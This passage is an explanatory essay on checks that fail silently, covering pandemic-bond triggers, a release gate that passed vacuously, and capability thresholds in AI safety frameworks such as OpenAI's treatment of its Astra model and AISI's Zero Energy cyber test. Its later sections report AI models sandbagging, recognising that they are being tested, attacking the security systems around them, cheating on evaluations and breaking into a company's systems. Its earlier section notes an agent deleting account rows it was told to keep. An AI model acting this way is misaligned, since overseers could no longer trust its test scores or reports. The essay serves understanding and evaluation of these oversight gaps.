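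The contract stated the conditions from the start, so there was no hidden fault to discover. The Congolese outbreak made their consequences visible about a year after the World Bank issued the bonds. Insurers use the term *basis risk* for a possible mismatch between a contract's trigger and the buyer's actual losses. Counting only confirmed deaths may have increased this risk, because a country with few laboratories confirms fewer deaths in an equally severe epidemic.

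The main argument for narrow triggers is that they make cover cheaper. Suppose investors put up $100 million for a year and would lose all of it if the trigger conditions were met. If the chance of that is 3%, their expected loss is $3 million, so they will want at least that much in return. If the World Bank removed the requirement for a second country and the chance rose to 12%, the expected loss would be $12 million, and the same budget would buy no more than a quarter as much cover. Even with the narrow conditions, the riskier class of bonds paid 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate.

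Fixed numerical conditions also let an insurer pay without first measuring the damage in each country, and the cash fund could help with smaller outbreaks. The defence is reasonable if the aim is to insure against rare epidemics that cross borders. But critics objected that money does the most good early, and these conditions released it only after many people had died. A lower price does not make the bonds useful against an outbreak that stays in one country, so a government that counted on them for that would have had false assurance, even though the contract worked as written.

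### A release gate that counted only finished checks

*Silent Success* describes a release gate, a set of automatic checks that a new version of a program must pass. The program searched stored sensor readings for specified conditions. The gate included two checks for false positives, which tested whether the program stayed silent when it should, and eight checks for consistency. On the recorded run, the gate passed after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of the false-positive checks and only six of the consistency checks.

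The missing checks left the count in several steps:

1. The checks used two databases. The software waited for one to be ready but not for the other, so some checks queried a database before anyone had set it up.
2. A step that should have loaded data caught the error, recorded a warning and continued.
3. The software marked each affected check "unavailable" and recorded no result for it.
4. The gate collected the checks that had results and counted the violations among them.
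5. It found no violations and passed.

Each step is reasonable on its own, since a check that could not run has no result and a warning is often better than a crash. But the gate never compared the number of checks that had run with the number that should have run. For false positives, it found zero violations in an empty set and treated this like zero violations in two completed checks.

Another rule combined the results of several checks into one answer and failed the build only if that answer was "false". If none of the checks ran, the software returned a special value meaning "no answer", so the build passed.

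The gate passed every build for about two weeks. Its short running time, partly a result of skipped work, could have been a clue, but people usually see a fast test run as a good sign.

The author repaired the gate by adding a third result, "unable to determine", and making it stop the build. For the false-positive section, the change has these effects:

| What happened | Original gate | Repaired gate |
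|---|---|---|
| Both checks ran and found no violation | pass | pass |
| Both checks ran and one found a violation | fail | fail |
| Neither check ran | pass | unable to determine, so the build fails |

The repaired gate calculates the expected number of checks from their definitions, so the number rises automatically when a programmer adds a check. The gate also now fails any combined answer other than "true".

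The build failed on the next run. The gate had again completed only six of the eight consistency checks, as it had on builds that passed. The build passed again only after the author had fixed the underlying problems and every expected check ran. Of the 11 tests the author wrote for the new decision rule, six failed on the old code. A simple test for any such gate is to give it a case in which none of its checks can run.

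Under the stricter rule, a temporary database failure can now delay a release even if the new program has no faults. To limit such delays, the rule is applied automatically in the shared build system but not on programmers' own computers, where they may work offline.

The repair shows whether the checks ran, but not whether the program detects what it should. One of the program's detectors exceeded its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped working, the gate would still have passed, because it did not use that detector's result.

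*Silent Success* recommends distinguishing three possible reasons for a zero count: the software evaluated the condition and found no case that met it, the condition is impossible to meet, or the software never evaluated it. The paper adds that static analysis can determine whether a condition is impossible to meet, but it can miss a condition that real data never meet, as with the bank's rule about "frozen" accounts.

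### Account books with nothing in them

The release gate passed vacuously, a fault related to an unreachable trigger. The gate could fail a build when its checks ran and found a violation. But on a run with no false-positive checks, the false-positive section would have passed no matter how many false positives the program produced.

The bookkeeping gate that Bhardwaj and colleagues built, which certified deleted account books as balanced, had a similar fault. It did not check for deleted rows, although the agent's instructions forbade deleting them. The researchers released three versions of their software with this gate before they found the fault. Their repaired gate keeps a list of the original transactions and rejects the books if any are missing.

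They found the fault by damaging files that the gates had accepted and checking whether the gates then rejected them. At first, their measuring software could handle only one kind of gate and skipped the others without reporting an error, so it covered 34 tasks. After they corrected it, it covered 57, including the bookkeeping task.

The measurements also left out many of the difficult cases, which made the gates' error rate look perfect. For 84 of 233 altered files, the software reported that the gate could not run and removed those files from the calculation. A result like "unable to determine" therefore helps only if the people or software using it keep it in the count.

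Of the 47 gate defects that Bhardwaj and colleagues report, 34 were wrongful acceptances, including 14 that remained after a partial repair. In another 11, the gate rejected bad work but recorded the rejection as its own malfunction, and in the other two it rejected good work. The paper describes all 47 defects as vacuous, but its own counts do not support this.

After further repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged files. This was weak evidence that the gates worked well, because the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find and fix the faults. They therefore left the gates unchanged and damaged files in a new way, removing the content but keeping the structure. For example, a contract might keep all its headings but have no text beneath them.

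The gates accepted 14 of these 60 files, or 23.3%. Allowing for chance, the rate could plausibly be between 14% and 35%. Ten of the 14 passed vacuously because a gate checked every item in a list that had become empty. Three others were documents with the required headings but no content.

The first count had been 21 of 67. The researchers reviewed all 21 and removed seven because the damaged files still met the task's requirement. One task, for instance, required that the tests contain no fixed pauses. Removing the tests' content also removed the pauses, so the gate correctly accepted the file.

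The 23.3% is the share of damaged files that the gates accepted, not the share of gates with a fault. It also depends on the type of damage and on one team's collection of gates. The same researchers searched the tests for their own software and found 14 vacuous ones among 2,811, or 0.5%. One was a security test that checked that no tool accepted a file's location, and it still passed when the researchers prevented the software from registering any tools. The two percentages measure different things, and neither is a general rate of vacuous checks.

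### Why case reports give no rate

One well-documented case can prove that a mechanism occurs in practice. Texas City shows that a reading can fall while the danger rises, and the 737 MAX shows that correcting a false alert can disable a true one. The software cases show that a gate can pass because the evidence it needs is never counted. Engineers can look for these mechanisms in their own systems without knowing how common they are.

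Researchers can't estimate how common these failures are without knowing how many similar checks work properly. Published reports could describe the same 20 failed checks whether the world had 100 checks or 100,000. The share of 737 MAX aircraft without a working alert doesn't show how often engineers make such mistakes, because all of those aircraft had the same fault. It measures only how far one mistake spread.

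Case reports also leave out many failures. Texas City and the 737 MAX received long investigations because people died. Another refinery may have a gauge that covers as little of its tower but never overfill it, so no one may ever investigate. But people who search for a particular fault tend to find and publish examples of it, which can make it look more common than it is.

*Silent Success* acknowledges this problem. It describes nine cases, including two from public software projects, but its author found those two while looking for the pattern and did not count the projects without it. The paper concludes that the cases are not evidence that the fault is either widespread or rare, and that a tenth case found the same way would not change this.

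A better estimate would start with systems chosen before anyone knew which had faults. Independent examiners would test every check in them and report the working ones as carefully as the broken ones. The surveys of security rules and hospital alerts come closer to this design because they began with collections of rules, although they did not test every rule all the way from hazard to alarm.

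## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models have safety checks that apply to a whole model rather than to a single message or reading. Many publish a *frontier safety framework*, which lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets the level of each ability at which the company will act. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

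The core of a framework is an *if-then commitment*. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of a dangerous ability, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends a pair of thresholds, one for the risk and one for the safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model can complete at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks, it will release the model only with filters that stop at least 99% of hacking requests. The company would then have to delay the release of a model that completes 70% of the tasks if the filters stopped only 95% of the requests.

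### Five steps from model to action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. If it reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. A dangerous model leads to action only if five steps all work.

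| Step | What happens at OpenAI | What could stop the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Staff decide whether the framework covers the model | Nobody expects the model to be dangerous, so nobody tests it |
| Test | The model attempts tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability | The tasks are too easy or measure something else |
| Score | Staff compare the result with a level chosen in advance | The model refuses, runs out of computing budget or hides its ability |
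| Judgement | An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence | The threshold has no measurable definition |
| Action | The company's leaders accept or reject the group's advice | They reject it, or nobody has specified the safeguards |

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. When it makes a smaller or adjusted version of a model that was below the High threshold, however, it normally requires no further safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a large gain in ability. This saves work, but someone has to suspect the danger before anyone looks for it.

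### Thresholds that models have reached

Some of the thresholds are within reach. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An inconclusive test was enough to trigger these safeguards, which makes the trigger much easier to reach than one that requires proof.

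OpenAI did the same with Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold.

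Another pause is harder to attribute to the threshold, because a real break-in prompted it rather than a test score. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, but only after a different model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

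Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must then reduce the risk sufficiently both during development and at release. The framework contained no such standard, and the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. On 18 August 2026, after the first warning about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The threshold had triggered a response, but outsiders could not use the 2025 framework to check whether that response was enough.

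Evidence from outside the company followed in December. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models could find a route on their own. AISI told each model to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research part of the network and gave it no hints.

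CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. It also reports AISI's view that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both. With 12 successes in 12 independent runs, AISI could be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network was above about 78%. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so the test was not easy enough for every model to pass.

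The result is mainly relevant to OpenAI's second condition, since the models had only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. It is less certain how hardened the target was. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, that one of Windows' defences was off, and that no security team was watching. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

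### Perfect scores that prove too little

A test's highest possible score can fall below the threshold it is meant to detect. Suppose a company promises to act if a model can guide a novice through the laboratory work for a biological weapon, but tests it only with 100 textbook questions. Even a model that answers all 100 correctly has not shown that it can guide anyone through laboratory work. If the company acts only on proof of that ability, the test can never trigger the safeguards, much as Microsoft's image filter can never reach a severity of 7.

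Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Even a perfect score could not show that Astra met OpenAI's first condition, which requires finding *unknown* flaws. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have learned about the tested flaws in training.

Astra's perfect score could not provide the evidence needed, so the company built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both through previously unknown flaws.

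A company can also treat a perfect score as a reason for doubt. The test can't show how capable the model is beyond that score, so the company can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. An easy test can still be somewhat useful if the company's rules require either safeguards or a harder test after a perfect score.

Harder tests can fail in the opposite way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

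| Difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Better models could score much higher on this test. But if a developer had set its threshold for action at one solved Elite task, or half of the Hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra would not have reached it, even though OpenAI rates the model Critical. Both models also did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to where a threshold should go.

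Even well-designed tests go out of date quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A better model cannot improve on the current success rate of 12 in 12, but for now the models still differ in time and cost. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

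### Words without numbers

OpenAI's framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or define "hardened". A model meets its High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could get from 2021 tools, but the framework does not specify how much help is meaningful. The announcement about Astra described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, along with the benchmark results, and OpenAI decided that the evidence as a whole was enough. Someone with a stricter definition of "many" could have placed Astra below Critical based on the same results.

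This freedom can be useful. A score of 100% on ExploitBench would have triggered a fixed rule even if Astra had merely memorised the answers, and it took judgement to notice the problem and order a better test. OpenAI sets numerical levels for its automated tests in advance, but treats them as indications for its advisory group to weigh. However, the same freedom lets a company explain away a high score, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its reasons are sound or merely convenient.

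Vague wording is common in these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

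The graders work for SaferAI, an organisation that advocates stronger risk management, and their criteria come from a proposal that one of them helped to write. They graded whether a commitment appeared in the document, not whether the company kept it, and companies have revised their frameworks since. The totals are low partly because the criteria draw on demanding standards from aviation and nuclear power. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the missing detail already appears in a competitor's framework.

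The wording of a threshold can now have legal consequences too. Stelling and colleagues explain that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises safeguards at a score of 60% breaks its promise if it does nothing at 65%. If it promises them for "severe" risk instead, it can always say that the risk was not severe. The promise may then go unbroken because its condition is never judged to be met, just as a rule about certain requests is never broken if none arrive.

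A precise threshold can be met too late to be useful. OpenAI gives two ways for AI self-improvement to reach its Critical level. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could give an early warning but has no measurable definition. The other is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes, for example, four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations before meeting this condition. The condition can be met and is fairly easy to measure, but only after the models it should have restrained have been built.

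### Five criteria at once

Before an ability gets a threshold at all, OpenAI requires that its risk meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the ability;
- the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- the harm would not have been possible with the tools of 2021;
- the harm is immediate or nobody can undo it.

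An ability that meets only four of the five criteria has no High or Critical threshold, just as a message with only one high score passes the message company's gate. OpenAI concluded that political persuasion did not fit the criteria and now handles it through other policies. It studies nuclear risks and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown as "research categories", which may lead to other precautions.

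The second criterion, that the ability be measurable, is the most awkward. It makes practical sense, because a threshold is hard to use otherwise. But if researchers do not yet know how to test for a danger, they also cannot show that today's models lack it. Stelling and colleagues found a related gap in most frameworks, which scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. A model with a new kind of dangerous ability would not trigger a company's thresholds for hacking and biology, however low the company sets them.

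Joint conditions can strengthen protection when they make a safeguard harder to remove. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI rigorously confirms this, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the competitor. By contrast, a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions for a Critical cyber rating.

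### Abilities that a score does not show

Every score discussed so far depends on what the model does during the test. Completing a dangerous task proves that the model can do it (in formal verification terms, the success is a witness), but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it and not have used it. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

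A model can score low on a capability test because its safety training makes it refuse the tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into forbidden hacking. Such refusals are useful in a product, but if testers measured hacking ability with a version that refused nine tasks out of ten, it could not score above 10% or reach a 50% threshold, however skilled it was. The framework therefore calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools. AISI likewise turned off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy.

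A limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) can have the same effect. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for one estimate of progress in hacking. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Its fastest run cost around $50, which suggests roughly 22 million tokens at the same average price. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but under the earlier limit it would probably have scored zero. AISI has since argued that tests of AI agents need to account for computing budgets, because raising the limit changes the measured ability.

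A model might also hold back during a test, which is known as *sandbagging*. This is harder to correct than a spending limit because nobody chose it and no setting reveals it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for tests, had identified the institute by name, reconstructed a timeline of some of its research and inferred who one human operator was. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may be able to tell that it is in a test. The finding makes it less safe to assume that a low score means low ability, though it does not show that a model concealed a dangerous ability to stay below a threshold. Bengio and colleagues had already warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

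OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautiously high figure for what the model could do. If a company would normally act at a score of 60% but has evidence that its tests may understate ability by up to 20 points, it can act at 40% instead. The size of that gap is hard to estimate because sandbagging conceals it. Researchers can get some idea by training models to underperform on purpose and checking whether their methods detect it. AISI has compared ten detection methods this way.

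A company also needs a known positive when it tests whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of them and Astra in none. Sol's attempts make Astra's zero more informative because they show that the tests can record this behaviour, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut may get credit for a skill it did not use.

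### Counting the computation

Lawmakers can set a threshold based on the computation used to train a model, which does not depend on how the model behaves. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its most serious risks, and report serious incidents.

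Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. The result does not depend on the model's behavior, so it stays the same if the model refuses, fails or holds back when tested. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below a threshold of 10²⁵, while 20 trillion tokens would bring it to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above.

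But the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If better methods cut the computation needed for some dangerous ability from 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a quarter of that, later models could have the ability at 7.5 × 10²⁴ and never trigger the presumption. A small model that specialises in biology could be below the threshold even without better methods. Bengio and colleagues also note that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more computation while a model works on an answer. The tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra used to break into Zero Energy were not part of its training, so a threshold based on training computation doesn't cover them.

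The threshold works better as a first filter than as a final judgment. Testing for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive, and most models are too weak to justify it. A count of operations easily identifies the largest models, which are the most likely to have new abilities, early enough for the developer to prepare safeguards. Under the Act, a developer can argue that its model does not pose the presumed risks despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

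That second route matters most for safety, but someone must first notice that the smaller model is dangerous. If only large models get thorough tests, the filter keeps small ones from producing the evidence that would bring them under the stricter rules.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set thresholds that the whole industry could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Because it reflects the result of training rather than the amount of computation used, it could identify an efficient small model that a count of operations misses. But it is weak evidence of whether the model can build a weapon or break into a network. A regulator could use both measures to decide which models need dangerous-capability tests, provided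 that either one is enough to require them. If a model had to meet both thresholds, the efficient small model would still escape testing.
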